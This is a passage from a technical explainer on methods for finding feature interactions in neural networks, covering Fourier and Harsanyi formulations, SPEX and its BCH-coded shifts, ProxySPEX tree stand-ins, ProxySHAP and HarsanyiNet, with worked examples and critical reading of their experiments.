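The amplification happens because two ANDs can be almost the same function. An AND of ten units and an AND of nine of those units differ on only one in 1,024 masked samples, so their separate weights depend on very few scores. The parity function of a group T is +1 if the masked sample keeps an even number of the units in T, and −1 otherwise. Parity functions don't have this problem, because any two different ones agree on exactly half of the masked samples.

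Every score function is a weighted sum of parity functions:

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^{|S ∩ T|} F(T).

The weight F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of T, and the Fourier transform computes it from the scores:

F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ_S (−1)^{|S ∩ T|} v(S).

For "never" and "fails", the invented scores were 0 with neither word, −1 with "never", −1.5 with "fails" and 2 with both. In that order, the coefficients are

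F(∅) = (0 − 1 − 1.5 + 2)/4 = −0.125,

F(never) = (0 + 1 − 1.5 − 2)/4 = −0.625,

F(fails) = (0 − 1 + 1.5 − 2)/4 = −0.375,

F(never, fails) = (0 + 1 + 1.5 + 2)/4 = 1.125.

The first coefficient is the average score. The last is the largest, and it raises the score when the sample keeps both words or neither and lowers it when only one is left. To get back to Harsanyi interactions, the analyst uses

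I(S) = (−2)^{|S|} Σ_{T ⊇ S} F(T).

No group here is larger than the pair, so its interaction is 4 × 1.125 = 4.5, as before.

A similar formula gives the Shapley value of unit i as −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over all groups T that contain i and have an odd number of members. For "never" this is −2 × (−0.625) = 1.25. The coefficient of the pair does not affect this value, because a pair has an even number of members.

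Each Fourier coefficient is an average over all 2^n scores, some with their signs reversed, so independent errors largely cancel. With ten units and a typical error of 0.01 in each score, the typical error of a coefficient is 0.01/32, or about 0.0003, compared with 0.32 for the Harsanyi interaction of all ten units. Parity functions are orthonormal, meaning that the product of two different ones averages zero over all masked samples and the square of each averages one. The squared errors of all coefficients therefore add up to the average squared error of the scores, so the transform cannot amplify noise.

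Converting the coefficients to Harsanyi interactions amplifies the noise again. The formula multiplies the coefficient of the ten-unit group by 1,024, so an error of about 0.0003 again becomes about 0.32. The analyst benefits only if she discards the small coefficients, which are mostly noise, before converting the rest.

### Reading a group from changes of sign

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, also sorts groups into bins, but it does so by parity. The analyst draws b random sets of units, including each unit in each set with probability one half. For each of the 2^b possible selections of these sets, she builds a masked sample that keeps the units found in an odd number of the selected sets. A Fourier transform of the 2^b scores then gives 2^b bins. Two groups fall into the same bin if, for every random set, both have an even number of members in it or both have an odd number. Each bin's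 value is the sum of the Fourier coefficients of all the groups in it.

To find out which groups are in a bin, she repeats the runs with a shift. She chooses some units and reverses their state in every masked sample, masking those that were kept and keeping those that were masked. The shift changes the sign of F(T) if it reverses an odd number of the units in T, and otherwise leaves F(T) unchanged.

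In an example with four units, the only nonzero coefficient is 3, for the pair of units 1 and 3. The score is then 3 if the sample keeps both or neither, and −3 if it keeps exactly one. The random sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The four masked samples keep no units, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. The last sample omits unit 2 because that unit is in both sets and drops out when the analyst selects both. The scores are, in order, 3, −3, −3 and 3. The Fourier transform gives 3 for the bin of groups that have an odd number of members in each random set, and 0 for the other three bins.

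Four groups belong in that bin: {2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {1, 3, 4}. Shifting one unit at a time shows which of them has the coefficient:

| Shifted unit | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the bin | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

The sign changes for units 1 and 3, so the group is {1, 3}. The five rounds use 12 of the 16 possible masked samples, since some samples occur more than once.

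If unit 2 also had a coefficient of 2, it would fall into the same bin, and the values would be 5, −1, 1, −1 and 5. When a bin holds only one group, its values differ only in sign, so the different sizes here show a collision. With {1} and {4} as the random sets, the two groups fall into different bins, so the analyst can identify {1, 3}. Subtracting its contribution from the shared bin leaves 2, 2, −2, 2 and 2, which is the pattern of unit 2. In larger problems, such subtraction also uncovers groups that were never alone in a bin.

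### A code for the shifts

Shifting one unit at a time would take 1,000 extra rounds for an input of 1,000 units. SPEX needs fewer because each shift reverses many units at once. The shifts come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code once standard in digital communication. A sender adds check digits to a message, and the receiver uses them to repair up to t wrong digits. For an input of n units, SPEX needs only about t log n extra rounds.

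In SPEX, the message is a row of n digits, with a 1 for each member of the group and a 0 for every other unit. The shifts are chosen so that the signs of the bin give the check digits. Since the message is unknown, the decoder starts from n zeros followed by the check digits. The message for a small group differs from the n zeros in only a few places, so the decoder can correct those places as transmission errors, which recovers the group.

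Decoding always succeeds if the number of members plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. Kang and colleagues set t to 5, so decoding is guaranteed to find a pair despite up to three wrong signs, but a group of five only if every sign is correct. Wrong signs arise when small coefficients share the bin with a large one. SPEX makes success more likely by treating values close to zero as unreliable and trying the most likely sign patterns first. It also checks that the group it finds belongs in that bin.

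SPEX then undoes the sign changes and averages over all shifts to estimate the group's coefficient. It draws the random sets three times, and if several bins identify the same group, it averages their estimates. It then subtracts the group from its bin in each of the three draws and tries to decode those bins again. It repeats this exchange between bins and groups, called message passing, until it finds no more groups. The resulting coefficients form a stand-in model that predicts the score of any masked sample.

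SPEX builds on an earlier algorithm that failed on every problem Kang and colleagues tried. They made many practical changes and left the theory for later work. SPEX therefore has no proof that it finds the right groups, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### How many runs it takes

SPEX needs about C · 2^b · t · log₂ n runs, where C is the number of times it draws the random sets. The experiments used C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, which gives 3,840 · log₂ n, or about 25,000 runs for 100 units and 38,000 for 1,000. The actual numbers were higher, at 31,488 and 43,008, because BCH codes come only in certain lengths and the formula leaves out the round without a shift.

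At 10 milliseconds per run, this takes about five minutes for 100 units and seven for 1,000. At one second per run, it takes nine hours for 100 units and twelve for 1,000. Several machines can share the work because SPEX chooses all masked samples in advance. Butler and colleagues, some of whom also developed SPEX, say that tens of thousands of runs can be prohibitive.

Testing every group of up to two units out of 1,000 takes over ten times as many runs as SPEX. With 100 units it takes only 5,051 runs, so enumeration takes fewer runs than SPEX if the analyst wants only the Harsanyi interactions of pairs and trusts scores on almost completely masked inputs.

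### Reviews, articles and arithmetic

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three collections. Sentiment has 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words, which DistilBERT, a small language model, rated as positive or negative. HotpotQA has questions whose answers require facts from several encyclopedia articles, and the units were sentences. DROP has questions that require adding, counting or sorting facts in a passage, and the units were words. For both sets of questions, they took 100 examples and used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was small even at the time.

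Each method learned from the same number of masked samples. Faithfulness is the R squared of a method's predictions on 10,000 new random masked samples. The table compares SPEX with the best method that scores single units and the best that lists groups, which was always Faith-Banzhaf. A dash means the input was too long for methods that list groups.

| Collection and number of units | SPEX | Best with single units | Best with listed groups | Coefficients in SPEX |
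|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 150 |
| Sentiment, 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – | 114 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | 82 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 96 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | 73 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – | 36 |

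For long inputs, SPEX clearly predicts better than any method that scores single units. On the longest reviews, it uses only 82 coefficients, yet predicts better than a set of over a thousand separate word scores. For short inputs, the claim in *SPEX* that it "uniformly outperforms all baselines" is too strong. Faith-Banzhaf was slightly ahead on reviews of 16 to 31 words and on two of the four HotpotQA length groups.

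The number of coefficients falls as inputs get longer, but so does faithfulness, from 1.00 to 0.71 on Sentiment. SPEX may therefore be missing more combinations in long texts, even if the model doesn't use fewer of them.

Shapley values did badly on this test, with an R squared of −17 for the longest reviews. A negative value means that always guessing the average score would have been better. This is unsurprising, because Shapley values are not designed to predict random masked samples.

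The test is also biased toward half-masked texts. A random masked sample of a 1,000-word text nearly always keeps between 469 and 531 words, and almost all of the samples that SPEX learns from are also about half masked. High faithfulness therefore shows that the stand-in model predicts how the network responds when about half the words are missing, but it is much weaker evidence for texts that are nearly complete.

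### Removing words and comparing with human labels

The removal test stays closer to the original input. For a given r, each method picks the r units whose removal should change the score most, and the analyst masks them to measure the actual change. With 32 to 63 units, SPEX did about as well on Sentiment as methods that list pairs, and it did better than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA. With more units, it did better than all methods that score single units.

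The size of the effects varies greatly between datasets. In the charts on Kang and colleagues' conference poster, removing three to seven words from a review typically changed the score by about 100% of its original value or more. On DROP and HotpotQA, the changes were below about 1.5%, so the methods differ there by a fraction of a percent.

HotpotQA also comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues calculated the average share of labelled sentences in each method's ten strongest interactions. With 1,344 runs, SPEX's average was 8.8 percentage points higher than that of the better of two methods that list groups of up to three. The lead was 9.2 points with 5,376 runs and 6.2 with 21,504. The chart of these results goes up only to about 30%, so annotators had not labelled most of the sentences in the strongest interactions. In one example with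 128 sentences, though, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three labelled sentences.

Agreement with human labels is weak evidence about interactions. A method gets full marks for finding a pair of labelled sentences even if the model uses them separately, and a model may answer from its memory or from an unlabelled sentence. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, raise the first problem, noting that the annotators marked a set of items without showing which belong together. Bin Yu also co-authored *SPEX*, so this is partly self-criticism. On their five-level scale of evidence, SPEX partly meets three levels. It does not address the other two, one requiring stable results that different users understand in the same way and the other requiring predictions confirmed by new experiments.

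The most persuasive evidence for a particular interaction comes from a changed version of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024, still chose the wrong answer 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model matched the prompt to the original puzzle and gave the usual answer to it.

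Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, tested this by rewording the puzzle. Replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. The test used ordinary sentences with no masks, so the result doesn't depend on the replacement token. The test would have been stronger if they had also reworded only "pulling" and "lever", because those two words might be enough to produce the effect.

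The explanation doesn't apply to every model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did about as badly on the same puzzle, with 11.8% correct, but SPEX found different interactions, including one among the words "you haven't yet" in the last sentence. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence only gives another reason not to pull the lever.

### When the search fails

SPEX depends on the model having only a few large Fourier coefficients, and a short list of Harsanyi interactions doesn't guarantee that. An AND of five units worth 1 has a single Harsanyi interaction but 32 Fourier coefficients, each 1/32 in size, and an AND of ten units has 1,024 Fourier coefficients. Parity has a single Fourier coefficient but many Harsanyi interactions.

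Crowded bins limit how many coefficients SPEX can find. With b = 8 there are 256 bins per draw. If 100 coefficients are large, each has a 68% chance of being alone in its bin in a given draw, and a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of three draws. If 1,000 are large, the chance of being alone in at least one of three draws drops to 6%, so peeling has very few isolated coefficients to start from. Raising b by one doubles the number of bins, but also the number of runs.

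Small coefficients can matter together even if each looks negligible. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* examined a related method that keeps only the largest Fourier coefficients, using COIL2000, a tabular dataset on insurance customers. Even with a cutoff of 0.999, the method discarded more than 48% of the coefficients, and its interaction estimates did not improve substantially.

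With t = 5, the decoder is not guaranteed to find a coefficient on six or more units. Missing a large group also has little effect on faithfulness, because random masked samples rarely contain the whole group. Suppose that ten words together raise the score by 10, while another word raises it by 1 on its own. All ten words are present in only one in 1,024 random samples, so they account for less of the variation in scores (a variance of about 0.10) than the single word does (0.25). An explanation could leave out the ten-word group and still have a high R squared, even though the group adds ten times as much as the single word to the original text's score.

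None of these tests checks the choice of baseline. The description of SPEX uses a mask token, but the text experiments replaced masked words with the unknown-word token, and the image experiment blurred the masked patches. The 10,000 test samples used the same replacement as the samples SPEX learned from, so a bad replacement would not lower the R squared.

The number of Fourier coefficients doesn't help spot a bad baseline either. The product of five factors that Ren, Zhou and colleagues studied generally has 32 coefficients whether its baselines are right or wrong. Checking which groups remain when the baseline changes takes another 30,000 or 40,000 runs.

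Repeating SPEX with the same baseline and new random sets would also be worthwhile, because a group that appears in only one of several runs may have come from a decoding error or a crowded bin.

### Work in 2026

Researchers have since kept the Fourier description more often than the coded masks. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) introduced OddSHAP, which uses the fact that Shapley values depend only on the coefficients of groups with an odd number of features. It fits a regression using only a small selection of these groups. Like ProxySPEX, it uses a simpler model rather than a BCH code to choose the groups, and fits that model to the scores.

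*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) compares the AND and OR interactions of different language models. It cites the sparse Möbius transform and SPEX as ways to reduce the computation needed to find interactions, but argues that a small set of meaningful words or phrases is often enough for such comparisons.

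## Reading interactions off a simpler or specially built model

SPEX needs tens of thousands of masked samples in a special pattern. ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, works with random ones. The analyst fits a stand-in model to the network's scores and calculates the interactions of the stand-in, which takes no further runs of the network. The procedure has four steps:

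1. Draw random masked samples, keeping each unit with probability one half, and run the network to get their scores.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to these scores.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, and keep about 200 of the largest.
4. Optionally, adjust the remaining coefficients by regression on the same scores.

A decision tree predicts a score through a series of yes-or-no questions. Here, each question is whether the sample keeps a particular unit, and each path ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, fitting each new tree to the error left by the earlier ones. Butler and colleagues tried 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trees, with paths of at most three questions, at most five, or any length. They chose among these settings by cross-validation, which fits the trees to four fifths of the scores and tests them on the rest. They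 adjusted the coefficients in step 4 only if cross-validation showed that this lowered the error.

### Reading the coefficients of a small tree

A leaf predicts a constant, so its only non-zero coefficient is that of the empty group. The analyst works back from the leaves to the first question. Suppose a question asks about unit i. Let A(T) be the coefficients of the branch for samples that mask i, and B(T) those of the branch for samples that keep it. Joining the two branches gives

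F(T) = [A(T) + B(T)] / 2 and F(T ∪ {i}) = [A(T) − B(T)] / 2

for every group T that does not contain i. The sum is the average of the two branches, and the difference is the part of the prediction that depends on i.

Take a tree that has learned the four invented scores for "never" and "fails". It asks about "never" first and then about "fails" in both branches:

| Branch | Leaf if "fails" is masked | Leaf if "fails" is kept | Coefficient of ∅ | Coefficient of "fails" |
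|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" masked | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| "never" kept | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Joining the branches gives

F(∅) = (−0.75 + 0.5)/2 = −0.125,

F(never) = (−0.75 − 0.5)/2 = −0.625,

F(fails) = (0.75 − 1.5)/2 = −0.375,

F(never, fails) = (0.75 + 1.5)/2 = 1.125.

The Fourier transform gave the same four numbers. The calculation for this tree wouldn't be any longer if the review had 100 words, because any group containing a word the tree doesn't use has a coefficient of zero.

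The coefficients of several trees add together. A tree with d questions on every path has 2^d leaves, and each leaf affects only the 2^d groups that the units on its path can form, so the tree has at most 4^d non-zero coefficients. For 1,000 trees with five questions per path, the limit is about a million. Most are tiny, and Butler and colleagues found that about 200 predicted the scores as well as the full set did.

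### Large groups that leave smaller traces

A tree-building algorithm adds one question at a time, always the one that reduces the prediction error most. This works well for an AND. Suppose the score is 1 if five particular units are all present and 0 otherwise. Random samples that keep a given one of these units average 1/16, and samples that mask it average 0. The difference is small, but it is enough to identify a relevant unit. Once the tree includes a question about that unit, the difference for each of the other four is 1/8, then 1/4 for the remaining three, and so on.

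A parity of five units gives the tree no such signal. If the score is +1 when the sample keeps an even number of the five and −1 otherwise, the average score is still zero after the analyst fixes any four or fewer of them. The tree separates the scores only once it has split on all five, so nothing guides it towards the right group among the 75 million groups of five that 100 units can form. SPEX handles this function easily because the function has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient.

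ProxySPEX therefore assumes, as SPEX does not, that if a large group has a large Fourier coefficient, some of its subsets do too. An AND satisfies this assumption because its Fourier coefficients all have the same magnitude. But an AND has only one nonzero Harsanyi interaction, so the assumption does not extend to Harsanyi interactions.

Butler and colleagues measure this property with the direct subset rate. Let F_k be the list of the k groups with the largest coefficients. Then

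DSR = (1/k) Σ_{S ∈ F_k} (1/|S|) · (number of units i in S for which S∖{i} is also in F_k),

where the empty group counts as 1. In their example, the list contains ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. Removing the only unit from {1} or {2} leaves ∅, which is on the list, so both groups count as 1. Removing unit 3 from {1, 3} leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing unit 1 leaves {3}, which is not. That group counts as 1/2, and the rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

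On 20 samples from two tasks, rating film reviews and matching images with captions, the rate was above 80% for all values of k tested. This rate could be misleading on its own, because a single unit scores 100% whenever the empty group is on the list. A list of the empty group, 79 single units and 20 pairs without either of their members would also score 80%. Single units probably don't explain the high rate, however, because another measure, the share of groups that can be built up one unit at a time without leaving the list, was close to 100%. The strictest measure, which requires every subset of a group to be on the list, fell somewhat for longer lists.

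The interactions behind this evidence came from SPEX, which Butler and colleagues ran until its R squared exceeded 0.9. SPEX's decoding is guaranteed only for groups of up to five units, so the lists may have omitted a large group without large subsets, which would raise the measured rates. Calculating all the scores for some inputs of 15 units would avoid this problem but would take 32,768 runs per input. Neither task involved a model that writes text, so the evidence doesn't cover the question-answering models on which Butler and colleagues also tested ProxySPEX.

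They also simulated a case in which the assumption fails, giving coefficients to ten random groups of five units but to none of their subsets. Boosted trees predicted these scores poorly. When all subsets of the ten groups had coefficients as well, boosted trees did far better than the lasso, a neural network or a random forest. A random forest trains its trees separately and averages them, so each tree has to represent the whole sum of effects, whereas boosted trees can fit different parts of the sum one after another.

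### How many runs ProxySPEX saves

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with a lasso that uses only single units:

| Collection | Examples | Units | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 20 film reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 50 questions | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
| DROP | 50 questions | 256–512 words | Llama |
| MS-COCO | 50 photographs with captions | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP |

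(The main text names Llama models with eight billion parameters, but the appendix names one with three billion.)

All three methods received the same number of masked samples,

α · n · log₂ n, with α = 2, 4, 6 or 8.

For 100 units, this gives about 1,300, 2,700, 4,000 and 5,300 runs, compared with 31,488 for SPEX at its usual settings. The formula is based on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few non-zero parts from few measurements. It assumes the number of large coefficients grows in proportion to n, and Butler and colleagues describe the formula as a heuristic.

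On 1,000 new masked samples per input, ProxySPEX was on average about 15 to 25% more faithful than the lasso. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of runs grew, but the lasso stopped improving because a model without interactions can't represent joint effects, however much data it gets. On film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs.

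This ratio may not hold for longer inputs. With 512 words, the largest budget in the experiment is 36,864 runs, slightly more than the 34,560 from the SPEX formula. The SPEX number grows only with log n if the number of bins is fixed. Whether ProxySPEX keeps its advantage for thousands of words thus depends on how many large coefficients such texts have, which nobody has measured well.

The saving in time was smaller than the saving in runs because fitting the trees takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX with DistilBERT and five times as fast with CLIP. The fitting time would matter less for a network that takes a second per run.

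In a removal test with the largest budget, masking the units ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than masking those the lasso selected. SPEX beat the lasso on film reviews but had too few masked samples to do so on the other datasets.

Outperforming the lasso is weak evidence that trees are the right tool. A captioned image with 85 units has only 3,656 groups of up to two units, so a lasso with pairwise terms would have been feasible. Including it would have shown how much of the gain comes from modeling any interactions and how much comes from the larger groups that trees can find.

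Two hundred coefficients are also a lot to read. Sanchez and Yu note that complicated logical combinations of words remain hard for researchers to interpret and do not directly match existing sources of knowledge. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to understand than single-unit scores, and suggest better ways of displaying them.

### How a good fit can contain the wrong groups

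If the network computes a parity of many units, the trees predict new masked samples badly, so the analyst at least has a warning. But a false group can go unnoticed because the trees can still fit well.

Suppose that two units each add 1 to the score and have no joint effect. A tree asks about unit 1, and then about unit 2 only if the sample keeps unit 1. Its best predictions are 0.5 if unit 1 is masked, 1 if only unit 1 is kept, and 2 if both are kept. Reading off the coefficients gives:

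| Group | True coefficient | Coefficient from the tree |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 1 |
| {1} | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| {2} | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| {1, 2} | 0 | 0.25 |

The tree has an R squared of 0.75, yet it gives unit 2 and the false pair coefficients of the same size. The extracted coefficients are exactly those of the tree, so the error comes from the tree. Fitting another tree to the remaining error would remove the false pair here, but with hundreds of units and a few thousand scores, the trees cannot correct every such error.

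Butler and colleagues point out that high faithfulness implies accurate Fourier coefficients. This is true of the coefficients taken together, but the coefficient of an individual group can still have a large error. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and R squared is 0.9, the squared errors of all coefficients add up to 0.1, so a single coefficient could be off by as much as 0.32. Converting the coefficient of a group of three to a Harsanyi interaction multiplies its magnitude by eight, so the error in the interaction could reach 2.5.

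An analyst can check a suspicious group on the network itself. For a group of three words, she randomly chooses which of the other words to keep, scores all eight ways of keeping and masking the three, and calculates their joint effect. The average joint effect over many such contexts should be −8 times the Fourier coefficient. With 100 contexts, this takes 800 runs. If the interaction exists only in the stand-in, the average should be close to zero. The check takes little compute because the stand-in has already narrowed the search to a few candidates, but it can't reveal groups that the stand-in missed.

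### Training images and attention heads

The same calculation works for anything an analyst can include or leave out. Butler and colleagues applied it to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Each image was a unit, and v(S) measured how clearly a network trained only on the images in S recognised a particular test image. They used results from 300,000 networks that other researchers had already trained, each on half of the images. They found interactions between near-duplicate training images, which together contributed less than the sum of their separate effects, and between images from different classes that helped only in combination. They didn't retrain networks without these images to confirm the effects.

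They also studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between positions in the text. They masked subsets of the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing their outputs with zeros, and measured the share of 120 US history questions that the model answered correctly. After 5,000 runs, which took about two and a half hours, they used the stand-in to choose which heads to remove. On the 111 remaining questions, the models with those heads removed were more accurate than those chosen by the lasso and the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions between heads in the same layer were much stronger in the later layers.

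These applications also require a choice of baseline values. Setting a head's output to zero may disrupt later layers by giving them inputs unlike any in training, just as a black patch can disrupt an image classifier. Butler and colleagues partly compensate by scaling up the outputs of the remaining heads. The problem hardly arises for training images, because an image can simply be left out of the training set.

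### A correction for the stand-in's errors

ProxySHAP, a method from May 2026, also fits boosted trees to the network's scores on randomly masked samples, but it calculates interactions directly from the leaves instead of from Fourier coefficients. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* points out that ProxySPEX has to trim its long list of coefficients, and that even the complete list would describe the trees, not the network. On nine datasets, working from the leaves was usually between two and more than 10,000 times as fast as using the coefficients, so ProxySHAP doesn't need to trim anything.

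The method can also correct for the stand-in's errors. If u(S) is the stand-in's prediction for v(S), then for the Shapley interaction index and similar indices,

interaction in v = interaction in u + interaction in (v − u).

The trees give the interaction in u exactly, and random sampling estimates the interaction in the remaining error, v − u. If the trees fit well, v − u is small and so is the noise in the estimate. The correction guarantees the right answer once the analyst has all 2^n scores. Trees alone don't guarantee this. In practice, sampling noise limits the correction mainly to pairs in short inputs.

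The comparison on 54 datasets is more informative about groups than an R squared, because it measures the error of the interactions themselves wherever the true values are known. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. Among the older methods, ProxySPEX was the most accurate with few runs and regression the most accurate with many. ProxySPEX's accuracy with few runs supports the claim that tree stand-ins make good use of them, and the researchers who measured it did not develop ProxySPEX. They did develop ProxySHAP, so its advantage over ProxySPEX still needs an independent test.

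In 24 of the 54 datasets, including all those with more than 1,000 columns, the model under study was an ensemble of trees, which gives a tree stand-in an obvious advantage. The paper acknowledges this and reports that ProxySHAP also did better on image, text and graph networks, and on artificial scores built from random ANDs.

The stand-in's settings also affected accuracy. With few runs or very many columns, 2,000 trees with at most three splits per path were more accurate than the default of 100 trees with at most six, but these settings did not improve ProxySPEX on large inputs. Two analysts with the same network, baseline values and scores can therefore report different interactions just because they grew different trees.

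The paper had no true interactions to compare with for CLIP, so it tested how well each method ranked image patches and words for adding or removing. On 200 captioned images, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better results for its running time than either ProxySPEX or a regression on pairs. The correction did not improve these results and made the calculation take about ten times as long.

### A network built out of ANDs

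An analyst who can choose the network doesn't need a simpler model to approximate it. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) introduces a network that computes its Harsanyi interactions along with its output and uses them to calculate exact Shapley values in a single forward pass.

Each neuron in the network has a set of children, which are inputs or neurons in earlier layers. The neuron computes a weighted sum of its children's values and returns this sum if it is positive and all the children are non-zero. Otherwise, it returns zero. The network first subtracts the baseline value from every input, so a masked input is zero. Every neuron that has the masked input as a child then returns zero, as does every neuron that has one of those neurons as a child, and so on. Each neuron is therefore an AND of all the inputs below it, and the final score is a weighted sum of the outputs of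 all neurons.

Suppose neuron A has inputs 1 and 2 as children and returns 2, and neuron B has inputs 2 and 3 and returns 1. Neuron C has A and B as children, so it depends on all three inputs, and it returns 3. The final score weights A, B and C by 1, −1 and 0.5, which gives 2 − 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The three terms are the interactions of {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. If the analyst masks input 3, B and C return zero and the score falls to 2, which is the interaction of {1, 2}. Dividing each interaction equally among its members gives Shapley values of 1.5, 1 and 0 for inputs 1, 2 and 3.

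In general, if R_u is the set of inputs below neuron u, z_u its output and w_u its weight in the final score, then

φ_i = Σ_{u: i ∈ R_u} w_u z_u / |R_u|.

The network learns which children each neuron should have. Each choice is yes-or-no, so it has no useful slope for gradient descent, and training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. After training, the groups are the same for every input, and only the sizes of their interactions vary.

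Chen and colleagues compared the resulting Shapley values with values calculated from all masked samples, using 8 to 12 inputs at a time. The typical error was between 10^−8 and 10^−7, which is rounding error. Two earlier methods that also estimate Shapley values in one run, DeepSHAP and FastSHAP, had errors between 0.27 and 1.3 on the three tables.

By design, these networks can have no more interactions than neurons. The version for tables has 300 neurons, so on the census data it can use at most 300 of the 4,096 possible groups of the 12 columns. The version for CIFAR-10 has more than a million neurons, but neurons at the same position share their children, so it has at most 2,560 different groups. Chen and colleagues argue that this is enough because ordinary networks also have few salient interactions.

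HarsanyiNet's accuracy relative to other networks varied by dataset. On photographs of 102 kinds of flowers, it classified 95.5% correctly, compared with 97.9% for ResNet-50, a standard image network, so it made about twice as many errors. On chest X-rays, it reached 96.75%, slightly more than the 96.3% of a network designed for the task. On CIFAR-10, it reached 89.3%, compared with 20.5% for ShapNet, an earlier design that allows only groups of up to four inputs in its exact form. Chen and colleagues give no CIFAR-10 figure for an ordinary network. Training a HarsanyiNet took about twice as long as training an ordinary network of the same size, and somewhat more than twice as long on the census data.

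A HarsanyiNet also prevents baseline values from splitting one AND into several false ones, because setting an input to its baseline value switches off every pattern that contains it. For images, however, the inputs are hidden features from ordinary layers at the bottom of the network, and these correspond only approximately to parts of the photograph. For the flowers and X-rays, the features came from a large pretrained image network.

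HarsanyiNet can't explain a network that already exists, because an ordinary neuron doesn't switch off when one of its inputs is missing. Training a HarsanyiNet on the same data produces a different network, and even two ordinary networks with the same design can differ widely in their interactions. The analyst could instead train a HarsanyiNet to reproduce the existing network's scores on masked samples. Its interactions would be exact, but as with other stand-ins, they might not match those of the original network.
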